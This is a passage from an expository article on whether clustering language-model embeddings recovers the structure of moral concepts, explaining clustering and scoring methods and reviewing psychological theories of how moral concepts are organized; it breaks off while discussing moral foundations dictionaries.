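# Can Clustering of Language Model Embeddings Recover the Structure of Moral Concepts?

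## The question and the tools

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a computer model uses to represent a word, a sentence or a longer text. Language models learn their embeddings from very large amounts of text, and words with related meanings tend to end up with similar vectors. Each vector can be treated as a point in space, and a clustering algorithm can sort nearby points into groups. Researchers have tried this with furniture, birds, place names, years and the vocabulary of ethics.

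In a simple version, a researcher lists fifty ethical words, looks up a vector for each in a language model and runs a hierarchical clustering program. The program produces a tree that places kindness beside generosity and loyalty beside duty. Higher up, these pairs join branches that look a lot like "caring for people" and "keeping faith with a group". The researcher supplied no moral theory. The tree might reflect how English arranges its moral words, how people group moral concepts, or something the model uses when it answers a moral question. It might also come from the program, which draws a tree from any data, or from which words turn up in the same paragraphs.

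A published taxonomy shows how much researchers' own choices can shape the result. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, extracted 3,307 short value labels, such as "patient autonomy" and "filial piety", from conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. The team embedded the labels and grouped them into 266 clusters, then 26, then 5: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values. They had chosen to have five top-level clusters and four levels before running the program. A language model refined the cluster descriptions, and people then reviewed every cluster and rewrote names that seemed unclear or wrong. This is a sensible way to make thousands of labels browsable, but it gives no reason to think that Claude's values come in five kinds.

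### The vectors

Studies cluster several different objects under the name "embedding", and a result about one need not hold for another.

- A *static word vector* is one fixed vector per word, learned from which words appear near each other. The best-known programs that produce them are word2vec and GloVe. "Just" gets a single vector, which has to cover both "a just ruling" and "just now". Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, construct such vectors directly from a table of how often each pair of words occurs together, compared with how often chance alone would put them together.
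- An *input embedding* is the vector a language model looks up for each token (a word or piece of a word) before any processing. It ignores context too, but, as Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024), in *Aligned at the Start*, point out, the model learns it as part of its own training and computes everything else from it.
- A *hidden state* is the vector the model holds for a token after a given layer. It depends on the surrounding text, so the two uses of "just" can come apart. A model with 16 layers offers 16 hidden states per token, and a study has to pick one or report them all.
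- An *unembedding vector* sits at the other end. The model compares its last hidden state with one such vector per token to score that token as the next word.
- A *sentence embedding* is one vector for a whole text. Some studies average the hidden states of its tokens, and others use a separate model built for the purpose, as Huang and colleagues did.

### Cosine similarity

Most of this work measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

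$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two that point in opposite directions score −1.

The formula for cosine similarity is simple, but what it measures in a learned embedding is less clear. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied a family of linear models and found that cosine similarities can be arbitrary. In some of these models the similarities are not unique, and in others they are a side effect of regularization (a penalty that keeps weights small). They expect deep models, which combine several kinds of regularization, to have the same problem in a form that is harder to see. Some encoders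 also place all their vectors in a narrow cone, so unrelated words have high cosine similarity. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) gives a way to check whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given encoder.

For moral words, the more serious weakness of cosine similarity is that opposites can score as very similar. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) explains that models that learn from context give *expensive* and *inexpensive* very similar vectors because the two words appear in near-identical contexts. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that the problem persists in the embeddings of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Moral vocabulary has many pairs of opposites, such as *honest* and *dishonest* or *loyal* and *disloyal*. A high cosine between two moral words may mean that they name the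 same good, or that one names the good and the other its violation.

### Drawing the cloud

Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so plotting them on a page requires reducing them to two. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) subtracts the average vector from every point, finds the direction along which the points spread most, then finds the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. PCA also gives the share of the total variance along each direction, or component, which shows how much a two-component plot leaves out.

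The other two common methods bend the space to keep neighbours together. *t-SNE* turns distances into probabilities that one point would pick another as its neighbour, then shifts the points around the page until the probabilities there match. *UMAP* works from a graph of nearest neighbours instead, a contrast that *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) draws out. It links each point $i$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours and gives the link to point $j$ the weight

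$$w_{ij}=\exp\!\left(\frac{-\max(0,\;d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the points, $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour, and $\sigma_i$ is a scale chosen so that the weights of $i$'s links add up to $\log_2 k$. A layout algorithm that treats links as forces then arranges the points in two dimensions, as *Topological Data Analysis in smart manufacturing* (2023) describes.

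The formula always gives the nearest neighbour a weight of 1, however far away it is. A word with no close relatives therefore still gets a full-strength link to something, and the finished picture can place it well inside a group. The original paper, *UMAP* (2018), offers the method for visualization and for preparing data for other algorithms, and people do run clustering on the output. Khatir and colleagues instead looked for groups in the full-dimensional graph, because projection can lose information, and used UMAP only for the illustrations. Even so, the number of groups they found depended largely on their setting for $k$. In the vocabulary of ALBERT, a small language model with about 30,000 tokens, $k=100$ gave 8 groups, $k=50$ gave 1,058 and $k=6$ gave 8,626. Nobody has a rule for choosing the right value. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a review of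 projection methods, says the field has not given its users clear guidance.

### Clusters and trees

*K-means* divides data into $k$ clusters, with $k$ chosen in advance, whether or not the data contain $k$ groups. *Clustering*, a guide to the Python library scikit-learn, describes the procedure in three steps. The program picks $k$ starting centres, for instance $k$ of the points. It assigns every point to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the mean of its points and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. This reduces the sum of squared distances from points to their centres but may reach only a local minimum, so different starting centres can give different clusters. The method works well on round groups and badly on elongated ones.

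*Ward's method* builds a tree. Every point starts as its own cluster, and at each step the program merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total squared distance of points from their cluster centres. For clusters with centres $c_1$ and $c_2$ and sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, that cost is

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,\|c_1-c_2\|^2$$

After $n-1$ merges, one cluster holds all $n$ points. The *dendrogram* is a drawing of these merges, with each placed at a height that reflects how dissimilar the two merged clusters were. Other merging rules exist. Average linkage, for example, merges the clusters with the smallest average distance between their members. *Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026) counts about 20 such algorithms and stresses that none of them produces groups until an outside rule determines where to cut the tree.

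The correct input for Ward's method also depends on the software. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, found that two standard programs in the statistics language R both offer a method called "ward" but expect different inputs. `hclust` needs squared distances, while `agnes` takes plain distances and squares them itself. The wrong input can change the shape of the tree. This matters for embedding studies because they usually start from cosines. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is exactly $2(1-\cos)$, so $1-\cos$ is a correct input for programs that need squared distances but not for programs that do the squaring themselves. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which applies nearly all of these tools to moral sentences, ran Ward's method on $1-\cos$.

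### Scoring a clustering

The *silhouette score* needs no labels. For each point, let $a$ be its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the clustering's score is the average over all points. A value near 1 means the clusters are tight and well separated, and a value near 0 means that points are about as close to the neighbouring cluster as to their own. Researchers often try several values of $k$ and keep the one with the highest score. In scikit-learn's sample run on a classic set of flower measurements, three clusters score 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson's clusters of moral sentences scored between 0.06 and 0.08, even with $k$ chosen to maximize the score.

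*Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) compares clusters with labels that people supply. Mutual information (MI) measures how much a point's cluster reveals about its label. It tends to grow with the number of clusters even when the clusters are meaningless, so AMI subtracts the amount expected by chance:

$$\mathrm{AMI}=\frac{\mathrm{MI}-E[\mathrm{MI}]}{\mathrm{mean}(H_{\text{clusters}},H_{\text{labels}})-E[\mathrm{MI}]}$$

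Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about which group a random item belongs to. The score is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a match at chance level, and negative for a match worse than chance.

Two results help interpret AMI values. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) clustered embeddings from more than 40 language models for 1,049 everyday items that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. The mean AMI was about 0.45 for input embeddings and about 0.55 at the best hidden layer, though matching $k$ to the human number of categories raised these scores somewhat. Reblitz-Richardson made a similar comparison using moral sentences labeled according to Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. The AMI peaked at 0.032.

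### Four words, two trees

A small example with the words *kindness*, *cruelty*, *fairness* and *cheating* shows what these tools do with moral words. There are two natural ways to group them. Grouping by topic puts kindness with cruelty, since both concern care, and fairness with cheating. Grouping by *valence*, or how good or bad something is regardless of the kind of good, puts kindness with fairness and cruelty with cheating. Here are six invented cosines for each grouping.

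| Pair | Topic version | Valence version |
|---|---|---|
| kindness, cruelty | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| fairness, cheating | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| kindness, fairness | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| cruelty, cheating | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| kindness, cheating | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| cruelty, fairness | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Start with the topic version and turn each cosine into a squared distance, $D=2(1-\cos)$. Kindness and cruelty are 0.4 apart, fairness and cheating 0.6, and the remaining pairs 1.2 or 1.6. Ward's method therefore merges kindness with cruelty first, at height 0.4. The distance from this new cluster to each other word comes from an update rule that Murtagh and Legendre give, where $n$ is the size of a cluster:

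$$D(A\cup B,\,C)=\frac{(n_A+n_C)\,D(A,C)+(n_B+n_C)\,D(B,C)-n_C\,D(A,B)}{n_A+n_B+n_C}$$

For fairness this is $(2\times1.2+2\times1.6-0.4)/3\approx1.73$, and cheating comes out the same. The smallest remaining distance is 0.6, between fairness and cheating, so they merge next. The rule then gives a distance of $(3\times1.73+3\times1.73-2\times0.6)/4=2.3$ between the two pairs, and the last merge happens at that distance. The valence version assigns the same distances to different pairs, so the arithmetic is identical and only the pairings differ.

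```
Topic version                      Valence version

kindness ──┐ 0.4                   kindness ──┐ 0.4
cruelty  ──┴─────────┐             fairness ──┴─────────┐
                     │ 2.3                              │ 2.3
fairness ───┐ 0.6    │             cruelty  ───┐ 0.6    │
cheating ───┴────────┘             cheating ───┴────────┘
```

With $1-\cos$ as the distance, cutting either tree into two clusters gives the same fairly high silhouette, 0.64, so the silhouette can't show which grouping the data contain. AMI can, but only relative to labels that someone supplies. The topic clusters have an AMI of 1 with the topic labels and −0.5 with the valence labels. Even a perfect match on four words is weak evidence, because there are only three ways to split them into two pairs, and a random split into pairs would match the topic labels one time in three.

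More important, each tree omits a contrast that is present in its own data. In a PCA of the topic version, the first component explains about 70% of the variance and separates the care words from the fairness words. The second explains about 28% and separates kindness and fairness from cruelty and cheating. This second contrast is valence, and the tree doesn't show it because the early merges follow whichever contrast is larger. A modest shift in the balance between the two, from a different layer or corpus, could make the tree group the words by valence instead.

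### Tools that start from labels

One way to find a distinction that is present but not dominant is to specify it in advance. People label a set of texts by that distinction, and a simple procedure searches for a *direction* in the space of hidden states that correlates with the labels.

A *linear probe* is a classifier that computes the weighted sum $w\cdot h$ of a hidden state $h$ and turns it into a probability. Training adjusts the weights $w$ to predict the labels, and $w$ scaled to length 1 then serves as the direction. The *difference of means* is the average hidden state of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones, and requires no training. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) computes a direction for sentiment both ways, and also by running k-means with two clusters and subtracting one centre from the other, which requires no labels.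 With more than two classes, researchers must choose what to subtract from each class's mean. For each of eight emotions, *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) subtracts the average of the other seven.

A successful probe shows that a distinction can be recovered with a weighted sum. It doesn't show whether the distinction is prominent in the space or whether the model makes much use of it. Reblitz-Richardson's probes distinguished sentences about each moral foundation from matched neutral ones (an easier task than telling the foundations apart) with perfect or near-perfect accuracy. In the same family of models, clustering without labels reached an AMI of 0.032.

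A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) brings in the labels later. It is a second model, trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned set:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, $f_i(h)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. For any one hidden state, nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and this judgement can be wrong.

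Showing that the model uses a direction requires an intervention. For a direction $v$ of length 1, researchers replace the hidden state $h$ with $h-(h\cdot v)\,v$ to remove the direction, or with $h+\alpha v$ to add it with strength $\alpha$, and observe what changes. Since any damage to the hidden states might hurt performance, a good experiment repeats the removal with random directions. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) tested a valence axis found without labels. Removing the axis degraded the reading of sentiment in three language models, while removing random directions of the same size lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 percentage points. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to morality, with directions for the foundations, finer features inside them, and interventions on both.

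### What "real" can mean

A hierarchy recovered from embeddings can be real in three senses. It is real in the *linguistic* sense if it matches relations among word meanings, such as those in WordNet, a hand-built database of English. It is real in the *psychological* sense if it matches how people group moral concepts when they sort or rate them. Shani and colleagues' comparison with human categories is a template for this test, though their items were not moral. The hierarchy is real in the *functional* sense if the model uses it, so that an intervention based on the hierarchy changes the output as predicted and a random intervention does not.

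These can differ. The topic tree above would match a thesaurus that lists kindness and cruelty under one heading as opposites. It would be a poor match for how people sort the same words by what they approve of, and a model might rely on neither grouping. No clustering can settle which moral view is correct, because even an accurate map of how people or models group moral concepts doesn't show whether they group them well.

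A hierarchy can also fail in two ways. A *method artifact* is structure that the clustering or projection method would produce even from data that has none. The test is to run the same procedure on random vectors and see whether the output looks any worse. A *co-occurrence artifact* is structure that can be reproduced from counts of which words appear together. Random vectors can't detect this, because the structure is in the data and survives a change of algorithm. The test is to build vectors from the counts alone and see whether the same structure appears. Nava and Wyart did this for ordinary nouns and found that the principal components split WordNet's categories from broad to fine, separating plants from animals first and birds from fish later. The unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, showed the same pattern. They conclude that such geometry need not reflect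 any mechanism in the model dedicated to hierarchy. In the moral domain, *MFTCXplain* (2025) built trees of moral categories using only the words in each category's tweets. In English, loyalty and authority shared the most vocabulary. The Italian, Persian and Portuguese trees looked different, partly because the tweet collections differed.

A tree that is an artifact of the method is not evidence about morality in any of the three senses. A tree that is an artifact of word co-occurrence is harder to interpret because it may well reflect real linguistic structure. Nava and Wyart's theory starts from the observation that words close together in WordNet occur together more often. The tree may even be psychologically real, since Shani and colleagues found that word2vec and GloVe, which use only word statistics, matched human categories about as well as modern language models at their best. But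 if co-occurrence counts can produce the tree, we can't use it to infer how the model itself processes moral concepts.

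## What studies of people say about how moral concepts are organized

Clustering can recover a moral hierarchy only if moral concepts form one. Psychologists have studied this question for decades without agreeing on how many groups of moral concepts there are or how the groups nest. This section starts with Moral Foundations Theory because several of the embedding studies described above took their labels from it.

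### Foundations and their two groups

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004 with four foundations: care, fairness, authority and purity. Purity is also called sanctity, but "purity" is the usual term in studies of people. Later researchers added loyalty and then, more tentatively, liberty. A foundation is a readiness to approve or disapprove of certain behaviour quickly and intuitively. Different cultures build different virtues and rules from these intuitions.

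The foundations fall into two higher groups according to how they restrain selfishness in a society. Care and fairness, the individualizing foundations, do so by teaching respect for other people's rights and welfare. Loyalty, authority and purity, the binding foundations, restrain selfishness by limiting freedom and giving people roles in a group. Liberty belongs with the individualizing foundations.

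The theory is mostly about differences between people, so its two-branch tree is not a safe standard for judging clusters of moral concepts. Landy (2016), in *Representations of moral violations*, reads it as a theory of which acts different individuals count as moral violations. The theory's best-known finding, that American conservatives tend to score higher than liberals on loyalty, authority and purity, fits that reading. These three concerns rise and fall together from person to person, as owning skis and owning a passport probably do, but that doesn't show that anyone thinks of disloyalty and disobedience as similar wrongs.

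### The dispute over the questionnaire

Most of the evidence comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Jesse Graham, Haidt and colleagues published in 2011. It has 30 scored items. Respondents rate how relevant 15 considerations, such as whether someone was cruel, are to their moral decisions, and how much they agree with 15 statements, such as "I am proud of my country's history".

Researchers test the theory on these answers with factor analysis, which explains the correlations among answers with a few unobserved quantities called factors. A five-factor model gives each foundation one factor and lets the factors correlate. A hierarchical model adds two factors, individualizing and binding, above the five. Researchers often judge a model by its comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better the model reproduces the data than a model in which all the answers are unrelated.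 A perfect fit scores 1, and the usual threshold for a good fit is 0.95.

In Graham and colleagues' data from 34,476 people, a model with five correlated factors fit better than the alternatives, but its comparative fit index (CFI) was only 0.824. Some later studies with the full questionnaire got a higher CFI and others a lower one. Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, added liberty items in Britain and found three factors, which they called compassion, traditionalism and liberty. Zakharin and Bates (2024), in *Correction*, put the CFI of this three-factor model at 0.87. None of the 19 earlier results in their table reaches 0.95, and the three highest come from studies that used only the relevance items.

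*Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) tested the hierarchy on 2,039 adults in Britain and found that it fit poorly. A model with two factors had a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.699, and a model with five had 0.724. Putting the five factors under two higher ones made the fit slightly worse, with a CFI of 0.719.

Zakharin and Bates then built a model that does fit, with a CFI of 0.964. It keeps care and fairness intact but divides the binding side into five factors: purity, sanctity, hierarchy, loyalty to clan and loyalty to country. It also has individualizing and binding factors, a factor for each question format, a left–right "tilt" and a general factor for how strongly a person endorses everything. The model has 232 estimated parameters, against 100 for the plain five-factor model, which raises the risk of overfitting, but it also fitted a held-out half of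 the sample and several other datasets. It missed the CFI threshold in a sample of 452 Chinese students. The model retains individualizing and binding as factors but not as branches of a tree, because an answer about loyalty depends at once on its foundation, the binding factor, the question format and the respondent's politics.

The question format alone turns out to matter a great deal. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed five samples totalling 464,229 people with a *bifactor* model, in which each answer has two sources besides error:

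$$\text{answer}_i=\lambda_i\,(\text{foundation})+\mu_i\,(\text{question format})+\text{error}_i$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_i$ measure how strongly item $i$ reflects its foundation and its format. This model fitted much better than the earlier ones, and using it changed how strongly the foundations correlated with attitudes and thinking styles. Wormley and colleagues leave open what, if anything, the format factors capture about morality. Format could also affect how moral sentences cluster, since sentences written to a common pattern can resemble one another for reasons unrelated to their moral content.

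Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, dropped the relevance format. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Their revised questionnaire has 36 items and splits fairness into equality, a concern that people receive the same, and proportionality, a concern that they receive what they have earned. They gave the candidate items to 3,902 people in 19 nations. Six factors fitted the pooled answers well, with a comparative fit index of 0.979, although a multi-group version of the model reached only 0.896. Equality and proportionality had an average correlation of 0.21, and about zero in Belgium.

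Atari and colleagues also looked for larger groups of foundations. For each nation, they drew a network of the six foundations, linked any two that still correlated after accounting for the other four, and ran an algorithm that finds densely linked groups. American answers to the old questionnaire, from 262,629 people, had split cleanly into the theory's two groups. The algorithm found a single group in 16 of the 19 new nations. Ireland and New Zealand had one group with care and equality and another with the other four foundations. In Peru, equality paired with purity.

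In an American sample that answered the revised items, two groups did appear, but proportionality was grouped with loyalty, authority and purity. The old questionnaire had no separate scale for proportionality and counted it as part of fairness, which was in the other group.

Each sample from the 16 single-group nations had only about 200 people, which may be too few to reveal a weak split. A habit of agreeing with whatever the questionnaire proposes would also make all six foundations correlate more strongly. Still, a larger study of 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana found a similar pattern (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025, *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*). The hierarchical model fitted about as well as six separate factors, but its two higher factors correlated at 0.97, so they were nearly the same factor. Equality stood out because it was only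 loosely tied to the group it was supposed to belong to.

### A tree built from predictions about wrongdoers

Questionnaires measure what people endorse. In *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, Landy and Bartels (2017) instead studied how people relate one kind of wrong to another, using a method from research on natural categories. People who learn that robins use a certain chemical in the brain will usually think sparrows are more likely than geese to use it too, because robins are closer to sparrows in their mental taxonomy of birds. Similarly, if people see unfairness and cruelty as closely related, learning that Joe did something unfair should make them think he is more likely to do something cruel.

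Landy and Bartels first had 1,267 people rate 244 descriptions of behaviour. From these they chose seven violations of each of six foundations, seven breaches of etiquette and seven acts with no moral significance, such as going parasailing. They matched the foundations closely on average wrongness (5.20 to 5.26 on a nine-point scale), because otherwise people might have reasoned that someone who does one very bad thing will do another.

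In the main study, 372 people recruited online in the United States each made 64 judgments, one for every ordered pair of the eight categories. A typical question described a person who pushes ahead of someone in a long line and asked how likely, from 0 to 100%, that person would be to drive past an injured man on an empty road. The answers were consistent enough across participants to suggest a shared picture. Landy and Bartels averaged the two directions for each pair, so 70% one way and 50% the other would give a relatedness score of 60%. These are the mean scores in percent, rearranged here to put the most closely related categories together:

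| | Fairness | Authority | Loyalty | Care | Etiquette | Liberty | Non-moral | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 63 | 57 | 55 | 52 | 53 | 46 | 42 | 35 |
| Authority | | 68 | 55 | 56 | 56 | 40 | 40 | 38 |
| Loyalty | | | 61 | 52 | 45 | 39 | 39 | 35 |
| Care | | | | 60 | 53 | 45 | 38 | 37 |
| Etiquette | | | | | 57 | 41 | 41 | 36 |
| Liberty | | | | | | 60 | 37 | 28 |
| Non-moral | | | | | | | 54 | 32 |
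| Purity | | | | | | | | 36 |

The individualizing and binding groups are hard to find in this table. Authority is closer to fairness (57) and to care (56) than fairness and care are to each other (52). Hierarchical clustering with average linkage, and a separate two-dimensional map of the scores, both put care, fairness, authority, loyalty and etiquette close together, with everything else further out. Landy and Bartels provisionally named the large group "propriety", since it covers explicit rules of social conduct that people learn early. The resulting tree differs from the one that Moral Foundations Theory suggests:

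```
Landy and Bartels                  Suggested by the theory

moral violations                   moral violations
├── propriety                      ├── individualizing
│   ├── care                       │   ├── care
│   ├── fairness                   │   ├── fairness
│   ├── authority                  │   └── liberty
│   ├── loyalty                    └── binding
│   └── politeness                     ├── loyalty
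├── liberty                            ├── authority
└── purity                             └── purity
```

The tree shows little grouping, because two of its three branches have only one member each. Applying average linkage directly to the scores in the table shows why. The result is, in effect, one dense cluster with a few outliers. Fairness and authority merge first, at 57, then loyalty joins at 55, care at about 53 and etiquette at about 52. After a gap, liberty joins at 42, non-moral acts such as parasailing at just under 40, and purity last, at 34.

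Purity is also unusual because its violations score only 36 with one another, slightly below their scores with care and authority. Liberty violations score 60 with one another and no more than 46 with anything else, so they look like a real category. Purity violations may just be a set of acts that people consider unlikely, since participants in the preliminary studies rated them as the rarest, followed by the liberty violations.

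Landy and Bartels took this problem seriously, and their follow-up studies can be sorted by how well they deal with it. The least affected are Study 2a and Study 3:

- In Study 2a, 100 people read about two wrongdoers and chose which one was more likely to commit a given third act. Both options involved the same final act, so its rarity couldn't favour either tree. The choices agreed with the new tree 61% of the time.
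- In Study 3, 367 people also estimated how likely each act was when they knew nothing about the person, and the analysis subtracted that baseline. Learning of a violation in the same branch of the new tree raised the estimate by 13.3 percentage points on average, against 3.6 for a violation in another branch. For the tree based on the theory, the figures were 11.6 and 5.3. Both trees captured something, then, and the new one captured somewhat more.

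The larger effects came from designs without this protection. In Study 2b, people read about one wrongdoer and chose between two further acts, and 74% of choices favoured the new tree. But the act favouring the rival tree was always a liberty or purity violation, so participants could have produced the same result by picking the more common act. In Study 4, which had the same weakness, the judgments of 96% of participants leaned toward the new tree. In Study 3, with baselines removed, the figure was 62%.

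Rarity probably doesn't fully explain these results. If it did, purity and liberty, the two rare kinds, should sit close together, but on the three-dimensional version of the map they are at least as far from each other as from the rest. Distance in the tree also predicted people's judgments even after a statistical adjustment for how rare or weird each act seemed.

The larger limitation, which Landy and Bartels acknowledge, is that they assumed a taxonomy from the start. Their follow-ups compared trees only with other trees. They also took their categories from the theory they were testing, so honesty could not appear as a branch, although they name it as a strong candidate. Different acts might produce a different tree, and so might participants from a culture where purity rules are part of daily life.

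They also do not regard the result as a refutation of Moral Foundations Theory. A person who cares far more about cruelty than about disobedience may still conclude, after seeing someone insult the boss, that the offender breaks rules and might do worse. The tree describes what people infer about character, which need not match what they value or how they would sort the words.

### One harm, or seven kinds of cooperation

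Other psychologists doubt that separate foundations exist. Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, argue that people make moral judgments using a single mental template of harm, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. By harm they mean what the observer perceives, which falls on a continuum. They argue that people condemn an act in proportion to how far it violates a norm, how bad it makes them feel and how much harm they see in it. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they say that people compare an act with a prototype of harm and judge it more firmly when the match is closer.

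On this account, someone who condemns a purity violation sees a victim in it, perhaps a soul, or a child who might copy the behaviour. Political disagreement is then largely about who can be harmed. A paper by Womick, Kubin and Gray, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Who is a victim?* (2026), sorts possible victims into four clusters: the environment, the "othered", the powerful and the divine. So even a theory that bases all moral judgment on harm has some internal structure, organized by type of victim rather than by moral foundation.

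A critical reply, SPSP's *Volkswagen Moral Psychology*, asks whether reducing every moral construct to harm is too good to be true. The worry seems fair, because if any condemned act can count as harmful once the observer perceives a victim, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Landy and Bartels's scores don't settle the matter. They show one dense cluster with outsiders, which is roughly what a single template would produce, but care is not especially central. Its average relatedness to the other categories is slightly below that of authority and fairness. Landy and Bartels had also matched the foundations on wrongness, which removed some of the variation that the harm account is meant to explain.

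Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa start instead from game theory, the mathematics of strategic interaction, and treat morality as a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. Each type of problem should therefore have its own type of morality. Wilkinson, Curry and colleagues list seven types in *Modular morals*: family values, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property rights. Four studies in *Mapping morality with a compass* (2019) supported a seven-factor model of the questionnaire built for this theory and did not support the five-factor model of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. This result favours the theory, though a questionnaire written around seven domains is more likely to produce seven factors.

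Seven parallel branches would form a flat tree, but *Moral molecules*, by Curry, Alfano and colleagues, treats morality as a combinatorial system in which basic types combine into more complex ones. Filial piety, for instance, looks like both a family value and a form of deference, yet a dendrogram can place it under only one of them.

### A ring of values

Shalom Schwartz's 1992 theory of basic values directly challenges the idea of a tree by arranging ten values, moral or not, in a circle. One common ordering is universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, and back to universalism. Neighbouring values serve compatible motives, so people who rate one highly tend to rate the next highly too. Values on opposite sides conflict, as benevolence does with achievement. Schwartz also names four broader groups, but the values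 form a continuum, and the boundaries between groups are drawn for convenience.

A clustering program would still produce a tree from such data. The heights at which items merge in an ordinary dendrogram obey a strict rule. If $d(x,y)$ is the height at which $x$ and $y$ first share a cluster, then for any three items

$$d(x,z)\le\max\{d(x,y),\,d(y,z)\}$$

In a dendrogram, the two largest of the three distances between any three items must be equal. If ten values are spaced evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart, the squared distance used earlier, $2(1-\cos)$, is about 0.38 between neighbours and 1.38 between values two steps apart. Any three consecutive values therefore have distances of 0.38, 0.38 and 1.38, which no dendrogram can reproduce. The program has to break the ring somewhere and put two neighbours on different branches, even though they are as close as neighbours that stay together.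 Because the spacing is equal, where the ring breaks depends on noise.

Landy and Bartels's scores also break this rule. Authority is close to both loyalty (55) and etiquette (56), but loyalty and etiquette score only 45 with each other. Subtracting each score from 100 gives distances of 45, 44 and 55, so the two largest differ by ten points when they should be equal. The tree is therefore an approximation to their data, though this isn't evidence of a ring.

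### No answer key

There is no agreed hierarchy of moral concepts against which to score clusters. Shani and colleagues could compare embeddings of furniture and birds with categories that psychologists had already established with people, but moral labels come from contested theories. Reblitz-Richardson's near-zero AMI against labels from Moral Foundations Theory might mean that the model's hidden states contain little moral structure, or that they are organized in ways the theory misses. A high score would have shown agreement with the theory, but not necessarily with how people organize moral concepts.

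The human studies also measure different things. Questionnaires, including those behind Schwartz's circle, show which concerns the same people endorse. Landy and Bartels measured what people infer from one act about another. Participants in these studies did not sort moral words by meaning, which would be the closest counterpart to clustering embeddings.

Researchers can compare the structure of their data with several candidate theories. The comparison uses a *similarity matrix*, a table like Landy and Bartels's with one row and one column per concept. Nobody designed these theories to predict such a matrix, so the entries below give what each theory seems to imply about it.

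| Account | Shape | What the similarity matrix should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a single template (Schein and Gray) | One cluster | All violations resemble one another, more so the closer they are to clear cases of harm. No sharp blocks, except perhaps by type of victim. |
| Moral Foundations Theory | Two groups | Two large blocks: care and fairness (with liberty), and loyalty, authority and purity. Smaller blocks for the foundations inside them. |
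| Taxonomy of violations (Landy and Bartels) | One large group and two outsiders | High similarity among care, fairness, authority, loyalty and politeness. Liberty and purity are far from these and from each other. |
| Morality as cooperation (Curry and colleagues) | Many branches | Seven blocks with no fixed order above them. Compound concepts resemble two or more blocks at once. |
| Schwartz's basic values | A ring | With values listed in circular order, similarity is high beside the diagonal, falls toward opposite values and rises again in the far corners. |

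## Clustering moral vocabulary

Researchers who cluster moral words often take them from a *moral foundations dictionary*, a list of words already sorted into the categories of Moral Foundations Theory. The three main versions were designed to measure moral language in sermons, essays and news, not to find out how moral concepts are organized.

### Three dictionaries

Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek made the first dictionary in 2009 by picking words from thesauruses and from conversations with colleagues. Stecker and Hopp (2025), in *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, put its size at 295 words. The GDELT Project, a news database that scores articles with the dictionary, lists eleven categories: a virtue list and a vice list for each of five foundations, and one list for general morality. Some placements are open to argument. For example, the samples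 in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) include "honesty" on the fairness list, although Landy and Bartels considered it a strong candidate for a branch of its own.

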